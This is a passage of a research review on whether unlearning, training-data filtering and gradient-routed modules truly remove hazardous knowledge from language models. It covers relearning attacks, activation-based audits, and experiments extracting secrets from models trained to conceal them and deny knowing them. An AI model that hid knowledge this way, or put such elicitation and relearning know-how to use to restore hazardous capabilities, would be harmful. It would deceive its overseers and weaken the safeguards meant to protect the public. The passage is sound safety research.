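RMU, which had the lowest residual, may be such a case. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder for each layer of an unlearned model to write answers from its activations, then tested it on held-out questions. RMU appeared clean when tested with linear classifiers, as it had in the original WMDP paper, but the decoders revealed severe leakage. On one question about a news story, three models unlearned by other methods gave the wrong year, while decoders at an intermediate layer gave the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues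 found recoverable information on WMDP, TOFU and a set of news articles. These results also call for some caution, because a decoder trained on part of the forget set may itself learn some of the material.

### Moving the unlearned activations into the original model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), three members of Jang's team, reverse the direction of the transplant in a test for language models. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, they copy whole activations from the unlearned model into the original one, without an SAE. The original model can answer the question, so the right answer should become less likely if the copied activation lacks the fact, and little should change if the fact is still there.

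They first do this with a model trained without the forget set. Let *dₗ* be the resulting drop in the log-probability of the right answer at layer *l*, and *uₗ* the drop when the activation comes from the unlearned model. The score averages *uₗ / dₗ*, limited to between 0 and 1, over the layers where *dₗ* is large enough to matter:

$$UDS = \frac{\sum_l d_l \cdot \operatorname{clip}(u_l/d_l,\,0,\,1)}{\sum_l d_l}$$

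A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model has no more of it than a model that never learned it. On one question about an author's genre, *d* was 1.299 and *u* was 0.299 at layer 13, so unlearning had removed only 23% of the signal there. The score for the whole question was 0.21. A simpler method, which reads the intermediate activations through the model's own output layer, gave 0.80 because unlearning had changed the form of the information enough to hide it from that method.

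Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 small Llama models that had learned TOFU's forget set and 30 that had not. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. It also identified unlearning methods that had barely changed the models internally. A model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts.

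The baseline matters because the original model's unreplaced parts might supply the answer. Lee and colleagues measure how much of the answer remains when the replacement is known to lack the fact, and compare the unlearned model against that. Their evidence comes from short facts about invented authors, and they have not tested the score on WMDP.

An earlier restoration study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), put activations or weights from the original Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B back into unlearned versions. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the last layers used their stored vectors, but not the vectors themselves. Unchanged vectors are evidence of suppression that anyone with both sets of weights can check by comparing them, without a transplant.

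*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) comes closest to using a feature dictionary to test for deletion. It trains a single dictionary on a language model's activations from before and after unlearning or other fine-tuning. Another language model then describes the features that changed. This helps predict side effects, such as damage to a neighbouring subject, but does not test whether the lost knowledge can return.

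### Checking a model before release

Most of these tests require the original model, and an attacker who had that model could simply question it. A test that needs only the unlearned model would be more useful to an attacker. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for one such test, which changes the model's activations. On the Harry Potter model, it raised the overlap with correct answers from 0.57 to 0.65, while one of the prompts in the paper reached 0.78. The overlap before unlearning was 0.97.

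A developer, by contrast, has the original model, the forget set and several candidate versions to choose from. When Lee and colleagues included their score in the selection, they chose a different version of one method, NPO, with a score 0.2 higher. The developer doesn't need a retrained model for this comparison. Leaving out that baseline gave almost the same ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994), although the scores no longer had a fixed scale.

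Goel and colleagues also turned their audit into a safeguard for a model in use. If the two classifiers give probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* that a question concerns forgotten material, its risk is

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\bigr)$$

For one author whom the unlearned Llama still recognised, the values were 0.92 and 0.85, for a risk of 0.82. For an author it had successfully unlearned, they were 0.95 and 0.17, for a risk of 0.12. Refusing the high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered general ability from 0.51 to 0.49. Because *p₁* comes from the original model, the provider must keep running that model alongside the unlearned one.

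SAE features could describe in readable terms what survived unlearning, which a single score cannot do. If a virology feature still responds as it did before unlearning, the developer has a specific fault to investigate. CRISP needs such a test on features other than those it silences. Jang and colleagues caution that SAE features depend on how the SAE is trained, and that SAEs can find features even in networks with random weights.

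The developer can use even an imperfect test, as long as a model without the knowledge passes it. If the unlearned model fails, the developer can repeat the unlearning or withhold the weights. After an open release, the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

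## Features against prompting in finding a concealed fact

An attacker who has downloaded a model can also use a feature library to look for facts that the model is using but will not state. A feature for such a fact may be active, and its label may reveal the fact. But the attacker could also try to get the fact out by prompting, which requires no access to activations, so the library is useful to the attacker only for what it adds to prompting.

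Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared features with prompting on harmless secrets. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. They then asked a second model, the auditor, to guess the secret with different kinds of help.

### Three models with a secret

The Taboo model, named after the party game, is a version of Gemma 2 9B that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations of hints. Another 150 examples trained it to refuse direct requests for the word.

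The gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, was trained to treat every user as a woman or, in a second version, as a man. When users ask how much iron they need each day, the female version suggests 18 mg for most women under 50, and the male version suggests 8 mg. If users ask which gender the model assumes they are, it replies that it cannot tell.

The third model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. It receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows the instruction but refuses to reveal it.

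To check that the models had learned their secrets, the team gave each one a task that required the secret. They told the Taboo model to think of any word and hint at it, and its hints should always have been about the secret word. The gender model answered 400 two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender, and the third model had to follow encoded instructions that were not in its training data. All three did far better than the original models, and about as well as original models given the secret in plain text.

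The training data also included ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft, the team left this chat out for the Taboo and gender models. Training then biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the Taboo word unrealistically easy to read from them.

### A feature for "smile"

Four of the same researchers had run a pilot a few months before. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), they trained 20 Taboo models, each with its own secret word. When the "smile" model gave a hint, one of the roughly 16,000 features in a Gemma Scope SAE fired strongly on several words of the hint, none of which was "smile".

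The team asked each model for ten hints and recorded which features were most active. The features pointed to the right word at least once for 7 of the 20 models with one guess per hint, and for 11 with five guesses. The team also tried the logit lens, which treats the activation at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and converts it into word predictions. It found 7 words with one guess and 15 with five. Asking the models outright for the word revealed none, but a stronger text-only method found 14, and a separate language model that only read the hints found 19.

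Even the 11 overstates how well the features would reveal an unknown word. The researchers had matched each secret word to its feature by hand, so a hit meant that this feature was among the five most active. Someone who didn't know the word would still have had to pick the right feature from the list. The pilot's models had also trained only on the game, so their activations may have been as biased as those in the later study's first draft.

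### Ranking the active features

In the main study, the team ranked features by a score that, like the ratio in DSG, counts against those that are common in any text:

$$score(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where *ā_f* is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and *d_f* is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it fires. Search engines use a similar formula to give rare words more weight than common ones.

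Suppose the concealed word is "croissant". A punctuation feature has an average activation of 10 and fires on half of all tokens, so with natural logarithms it scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. The croissant feature has an average activation of only 3 but fires on one token in 10,000, so it scores 3 × 9.21 = 27.6 and ranks first.

The team used public SAEs made for the original models. For the two Gemma models, they used Gemma Scope and took the feature descriptions and frequencies from Neuronpedia, so this is a fair test of what a public library offers. They showed the auditor either the library's descriptions of the top features or the words whose embeddings lie closest to each feature's direction.

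A feature's description can differ from the words closest to the feature. In one example from the "gold" model, five of the 18 highest-ranked descriptions mention gold, but another refers to yellow fever and associated viruses. The words closest to that feature are all forms of "yellow", so the description is much too narrow. Anyone searching the model for signs of virology would have found this description, even though the model was playing a guessing game about gold.

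### How often the auditor guessed right

The auditor was a smaller model with four or eight billion parameters. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one aid, and was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five came to the instruction in meaning, so the figures for the hidden instruction are similarity scores, not success rates.

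In the first test, the exchanges were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice about posture. All figures are percentages:

| Aid | Secret word | Hidden instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Words closest to the activation | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| SAE features, as descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| SAE features, as closest words | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

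Reading activations clearly helped the auditor. To confirm that the help came from the secret, the team gave the auditor the same kinds of information from the original model, which had no secret. With SAE descriptions from that model, the auditor succeeded 19.0% of the time on the word and 50.0% on gender. These irrelevant features made the auditor do worse on the word than it did with no features, and they did not help on gender.

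Feature descriptions beat lists of words on gender, by 85.4% to 57.6%, although Cywiński and colleagues conclude that lists of words are more useful on all three models. A plausible reason is that a description such as "female pronouns" states an attribute directly, whereas a list of words can mix both genders. Part of the lead over the logit lens may have come from an extra step in which the auditor first discarded features unrelated to gender. Even so, gender is the secret on which a library's labels did best.

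In the second test, the exchanges were direct attempts to get the secret, which the models usually refused. Only here did the team include text-only methods:

| Aid | Secret word | Hidden instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words closest to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE features, as descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
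| SAE features, as closest words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Best text-only method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The best text-only method is a form of prompting that needs more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window allows, but no access to activations. It almost always revealed the gender and came very close to the hidden instruction.

No method recovered the secret word reliably. The team reports that methods that read activations did best on this model, but this is based on the ordinary requests, where the text-only methods were not part of the comparison. The team also found that training had mainly suppressed the English word and left the concept accessible. A variation on a text-only method that used this did far better.

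Reading the model's activations failed on the secret word for a different reason. A model can refuse to name its word without representing the word internally. The team found that the activations represented the word in only a fraction of the refusals, but in most cases when the same model was producing a hint. A feature can therefore reveal a fact only while the model is using that fact.

Reading a model's active features may not uncover hazardous knowledge that the model refuses to discuss. To refuse, the model may need to recognise the subject but not work out the answer, so the active features may reveal only the subject. This is an inference from the Taboo result, and nobody has tested it on a hazardous subject.

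### What the library added to prompting

In the direct tests, the best SAE result was lower than the best text-only result by 10.7 points for gender, 54.3 points for the instruction, and 4.3 points for the word. On these models, an attacker would have had little reason to switch from prompting to reading the library's features.

Cywiński and colleagues trained the models to resist direct requests but not the text-only methods that worked best. If a developer trained against those methods too, reading activations might be the better option. The team calls for tests on models whose secrets are harder to extract.

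The auditor was also weak and performed poorly when given more than about 50 feature descriptions at once. The team says a person or a stronger model could sort through them easily. This weakness probably hurt the feature-based methods more than the text-only ones, because a successful prompt makes the model output the secret, leaving the auditor little to interpret.

Finally, the text-only methods depended on careful wording. The team tried ten phrasings of one method on the gender model, and success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. They picked the best phrasing using known answers, which an attacker looking for an unknown fact would not have. The features benefited from similar tuning, since the team chose the layer by experiment for both Gemma models and picked tokens to suit each secret.

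Features and prompts may also work better together than separately, but the team did not report combining them. They did combine one text-only method with random noise in the activations, which made almost no difference on gender and lowered the instruction score from 95.9 to 92.3.

### Newer ways of reading activations

Other researchers have since used these models to test methods that compete with SAEs. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. An auditor can give the oracle the activations from a refusal and ask what the secret word is. The oracle's training data came from about a million simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text from its activations, and included nothing from models that conceal a fact.

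The oracle beat every earlier method of reading activations on all three secrets. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three secrets. The exception must be the hidden instruction, where prompting had reached 96.8%. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the team has released its oracles publicly.

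*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a reader that needs no training. The researchers ran about 3,900 ordinary documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around it. Given an unfamiliar activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored ones, guesses what their texts have in common, removes the corresponding direction from the activation and searches again. The researchers report that this beats both SAE features and activation oracles at finding secrets. Their SAE comparison used the ranking method from the 2025 study.

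Balasubramanian and Feizi think of an SAE as a compressed copy of the text it was trained on, from which a user can learn little that they couldn't find by searching the text. Their method did poorly on American legislation until they added some legal documents to the database. A developer or an attacker could likewise extend it to a hazardous subject by adding texts on that subject, but those texts might already contain what the attacker wants.

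The 2025 ranking therefore only partly holds. Prompting is still well ahead on the hidden instruction, but an oracle now does better than prompting on the secret word. SAE features have dropped further behind, including on gender, where they had been the best way to read the activations. If an attacker needed to read activations, a feature library would no longer be the obvious tool.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. Its experiments use newly trained Taboo models, some of which keep giving hints while others mostly refuse. A model may still represent its word even if it does not disclose it or an oracle does not report it.

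### From a concept to a procedure

Cywiński and colleagues trained each of the three artificial secrets into its model in a single round of fine-tuning. They expect secrets that arise more naturally to be spread more widely through a model and harder to read. According to the full title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), how interpretable such deliberately flawed models are "strongly depends on training methodology". This fits the team's experience with the missing chat data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more realistic case, Chinese models that withhold information because their developers censored them.

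The secrets also contain little information. The user's gender has two options, or one bit. The pilot's words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns, so each carries about ten bits. A recipe with ten steps and eight plausible options at each would take 30 bits, because the cook needs the right one out of about a billion possible recipes. The auditor also knew in advance that it was looking for a word, a gender or an instruction, whereas an attacker may not know which part of an answer is missing.

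A list of active features is poorly suited to filling in missing details. If a model were hiding a croissant recipe, features for butter, folding and ovens might all be active. Anyone could guess that the recipe involves these, and the features probably wouldn't show how many times to fold the dough or how long to bake it. The list also has no order, so it wouldn't show which step comes first.

The hidden instruction comes closest to a procedure, because the auditor had to recover several words in the right order. The auditor worked through the encoded text piece by piece, guessed possible words at each position, discarded those related to the conversation, and assembled the rest into a phrase. With SAE features it reached 42.5 at best. The team gives two reasons: the SAE needs a feature for every concept in the instruction, and even when it has one, the description is often too broad to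 identify the word.

The auditor could also tell the order of the words from the positions of the activations, because the instruction was already in the prompt and the model decoded it one word at a time. Remembered knowledge, such as a recipe stored in the weights, gives no such sequence until the model starts to write it, and by then an attacker can read the output without using the features.

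## Models that never learned the knowledge or keep it in a removable part

Steering, like any elicitation method that supplies no information of its own, can only bring out knowledge already in the weights. A developer could therefore try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start, or train the model so that this knowledge collects in a part that can be removed.

### Filtering the training data

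In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions.

The full filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that classifies the text as a whole. A similar list for baking might contain "lamination" and "proofing". It would flag croissant recipes, but also a page about damp-proofing a floor before lamination, which the classifier should let through. About 92% of web documents never reach the classifier, so the whole filter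 adds less than 1% to the computation used for training.

On test documents, the list alone caught 98% of the papers it was meant to, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The team still used it alone for the strong filter, which dropped 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later mixture. The weak filter treats web text the same way but also applies the classifier to the later mixture, and it dropped 5.0% of that mixture.

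To reduce the effect of wording clues, O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, because three other models could all answer them from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options from the model and checked which of the four answers it found most probable. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
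| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they stayed about 10 points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because general biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers. The filters did little damage to general ability, though even the unfiltered model was not very capable. The team had trained it just enough to pass 50% on the original WMDP biology test. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from what the filters left in.

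For comparison, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. When the answer options were shown, the circuit-broken model scored lower than the filtered models. A model whose knowledge is suppressed can therefore score lower on WMDP than a model that was never trained on the material.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

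The order changed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on papers from the biology forget set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing protections added after training withstood. Because the papers supply the missing knowledge, the test measures how much text and computing someone needs to teach a model the subject, and is weaker evidence of whether the model had kept any of it.

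Training on ordinary Wikipedia text gives better evidence on that point. It quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. General articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model the answers to specialised biology questions, so it must have retained most of them.

In another test, which was similar to steering, the team searched for changes to the activations that would make a model answer biology questions correctly. The changes worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The team suspects that the changes made the models better at picking from a list without giving them any knowledge of biology. Someone who wants to know a fact has no list of four answers to pick from, so the result with hidden options is more relevant to elicitation. The changes failed there even though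 the team had optimised them for correct answers, which nobody does for the features in a public library. This fits the condition that steering can't supply knowledge the weights lack.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts from the forget set, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given the text. The team points out that someone who can find the text could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

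Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI reduced the biology in the training data of its open model gpt-oss and expected it to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability. But according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues note that no large developer has published precise details of its filtering, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI removed too little or the model learned the same material from other text.

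*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information is the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models resist further training. The filtered and unfiltered models can trade places in how fast they recover, even when their training data stays the same. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the knowledge. The Wikipedia test is less affected by this problem because it depends on whether the answers come back at all.

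Developers may be able to train a model to resist learning the filtered knowledge later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and interrupted the training with steps that made medical text less predictable to the model. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They targeted medicine in general, which few developers would want to remove, so the method still needs to be tested on a narrow hazardous subject closely related to useful ones.

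### A module for each subject

Filtering produces one model with fixed knowledge, so a provider who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to produce both versions from a single training run. The company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

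GRAM adds small modules to the MLP block in every layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the block is

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{in})$$

where *E₁* is the large general-purpose core, the other *Eᵢ* are the modules, and *mᵢ* is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Suppose that at the word "croissant" the core produces (2, 1) and a pastry module produces (0.4, 1.5). With the module on, the output is (2.4, 2.5). Without it, the output is (2, 1), which contains only what the core has learned for itself.

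The training rules determine where the knowledge goes. When the model reads virology text, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. On general text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core's weights as frozen whenever the model reads text on a sensitive subject. In the main experiment, they were frozen only about half the time, so some virology knowledge could still reach the core.

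For this experiment, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is harmless and stands in for specialised code. The general text included papers from the same source as some of the papers on sensitive subjects, so that a module could not succeed just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

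### GRAM, filtering and unlearning compared

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge of a subject by how well a model predicts text about it. They compare the model with a baseline trained on everything, and find the point in the baseline's training at which it predicted the text equally well. If *L(s)* is the baseline's loss on the subject after *s* training steps, the compute ratio is

$$CR = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

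A ratio of 0.5 means the model does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ratio rarely gets near zero, because much of what helps predict a virology paper is ordinary English. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 with the matching module removed, so deleting the module worked about as well as never training on the topic. For a topic that both methods kept, the ratio was 0.99.

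GRAM also came close to filtering on the four real subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, and GRAM needed one. The team also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. MaxEnt produced a low ratio on the forgotten subjects, but a small amount of further training reversed most of the effect. GRAM and filtering were both much more resistant to further training.

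That durability test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens rather than 300 million. It was enough to show that MaxEnt isn't durable, but it doesn't show how GRAM would hold up against longer training on more text. Roland and colleagues expect that more training would bring back part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

A simpler method, which trains one model on filtered text and then adds a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject, did as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better when the team switched on several subjects at once. Its modules worked together without loss, so four of them give 16 possible versions of the model, whereas combining LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject.

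GRAM also handles missing labels better than filtering or LoRA. When the team removed the labels from half of the training data, the average ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Filtering and LoRA have to treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and the virology module, which already specialises in the subject, seems to absorb most of the knowledge. Real collections of text have many missing labels, so this is the strongest practical argument for GRAM. However, the team removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss the most unusual documents.

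The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and forgotten subjects widened with size. The ratio can overstate this improvement because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack. The team has not measured whether the models can answer questions or carry out tasks, and does not know how chat training would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

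Developers use an SAE to find knowledge after training has spread it through the model. With GRAM, they choose before training where the knowledge should go, so they don't have to guess from examples what a module contains, and they can delete the module before releasing the weights. But a module covers a whole subject, like the broad features that a keyword search finds. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a hazardous skill from a useful one that depends on the same knowledge.

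### Why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly

Most models have already been trained on the hazardous text, so their developers can only try to make them unlearn it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that change the weights by further training. No family of methods they covered made a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The common methods mostly hide knowledge, and brief further training restores much of it. Shankar and colleagues argue that hiding may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge needs to be truly deleted.

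Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the quick return. They sorted the directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of minor directions carries details. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that comes back along direction *k* is

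$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where *σₖ²* is the variation along the direction, *T* is the amount of further training and *c* is a constant. If the exponent for a dominant direction is −3, about 95% of the change comes back. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the exponent is −0.03 and only 3% comes back.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activation before computing the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes into the minor ones. MCU can be added to other methods. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP blocks to give outputs unrelated to their original ones on the forget set. They ran MLP Breaking with and without CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

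To test for hidden knowledge, Xiao and colleagues made the model unlearn a whole set of facts, trained it again on 80% of them and asked about the other 20%. The two parts had as little overlap as possible, so a correct answer about the second part is more likely to be an old memory than a new lesson. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Subject | Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
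|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (originally 57.6) | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| | RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Biology (originally 64.0) | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| | RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

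After RMU, the model regained about 90% of the accuracy it had lost on cybersecurity and 62% on biology. The best combination stayed within a few points of chance on biology and left MMLU accuracy almost at its original 65.1%. Most of this large improvement over RMU comes from MLP Breaking and CIR. Adding MCU to RMU made a difference of about one point.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which exaggerates MCU's contribution on cybersecurity. MCU narrowed this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of the reduction came from a higher score before relearning. The other half was a 5.6-point drop in accuracy after relearning. That drop seems to depend on which directions are removed, because removing random directions left accuracy after relearning at 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

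Their account could also explain why some unlearning with SAEs is easily undone. If SAEs favour high-energy directions, as Zehavi and colleagues argued, a public library may describe the dominant directions best. Unlearning by silencing library features would then change the part of the activation that further training restores most easily. Llama's large recovery after CRISP fits this idea, but no experiment has tested it.

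### What a library offers someone who has the weights

Someone who downloads a model whose developer used a common unlearning method could probably restore much of the hazardous knowledge with further training. A feature library would therefore give them only a second way to do something that is already easy.

If the developer filtered the training data well or deleted a GRAM module, the model has little hazardous knowledge for feature amplification to recover. An existing feature library would not fit a model trained from scratch on filtered text, because each training run arranges activations differently. Someone could train new SAEs for the filtered model, but their features would still describe only what that model had learned. Anyone seeking the missing knowledge would have to supply it through further training or in the prompt.

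A library could be more useful against unlearning that resists further training. Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning and say that other attacks may require additional defences. If a method blocks relearning but leaves facts that steering can recover, the library's ready-made directions would save an attacker some work. A library could also appeal to someone with enough computing power to run a large model but not to train it, though the experiments on lost trivia suggest that this person would need many known answers to identify which features help.

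*Deep Ignorance* released filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken models, which would allow a direct test of whether features can only bring out what a model already contains. Researchers could amplify biology features in each model and compare the scores with the answer options hidden. If so, the circuit-broken model might improve, but the filtered one should not.

### Signals that survived filtering in a DNA model

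A model may still learn something about a subject that is left out of its training data. A model trained on hundreds of recipes for puff pastry and brioche, but none for croissants, could probably make a fair guess at a croissant recipe. The DNA model Evo 2 is a real example. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, partly to prevent misuse.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, which tests how well such models can still predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that brief further training largely restored Evo 2's ability to predict the excluded kinds of sequences. Without any further training of the model, simple classifiers applied to its internal activations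 also found signals about the effects of mutations. These signals were about as informative as those from a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

However, the predictions correlated only weakly with the measured effects of mutations, at about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. Wei and colleagues consider this far too unreliable for malicious use. Matching an unfiltered model is also less alarming if that model predicts poorly too. The data on disease severity covered only influenza A, so those results may not apply to other viruses.

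The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from the kind of knowledge involved. An isolated fact from a virology paper is hard to infer from other text, but a DNA model learns patterns that viruses share with other sequences. A feature library for Evo 2 could in principle pick up signals that the filter left behind. However, the classifiers found those signals without one, and a library would make weak signals easier to read, not stronger. BioRiskEval concludes that filtering is risky as the sole defence, not that it is useless, and Evo 2 is the only filtered model it tested.
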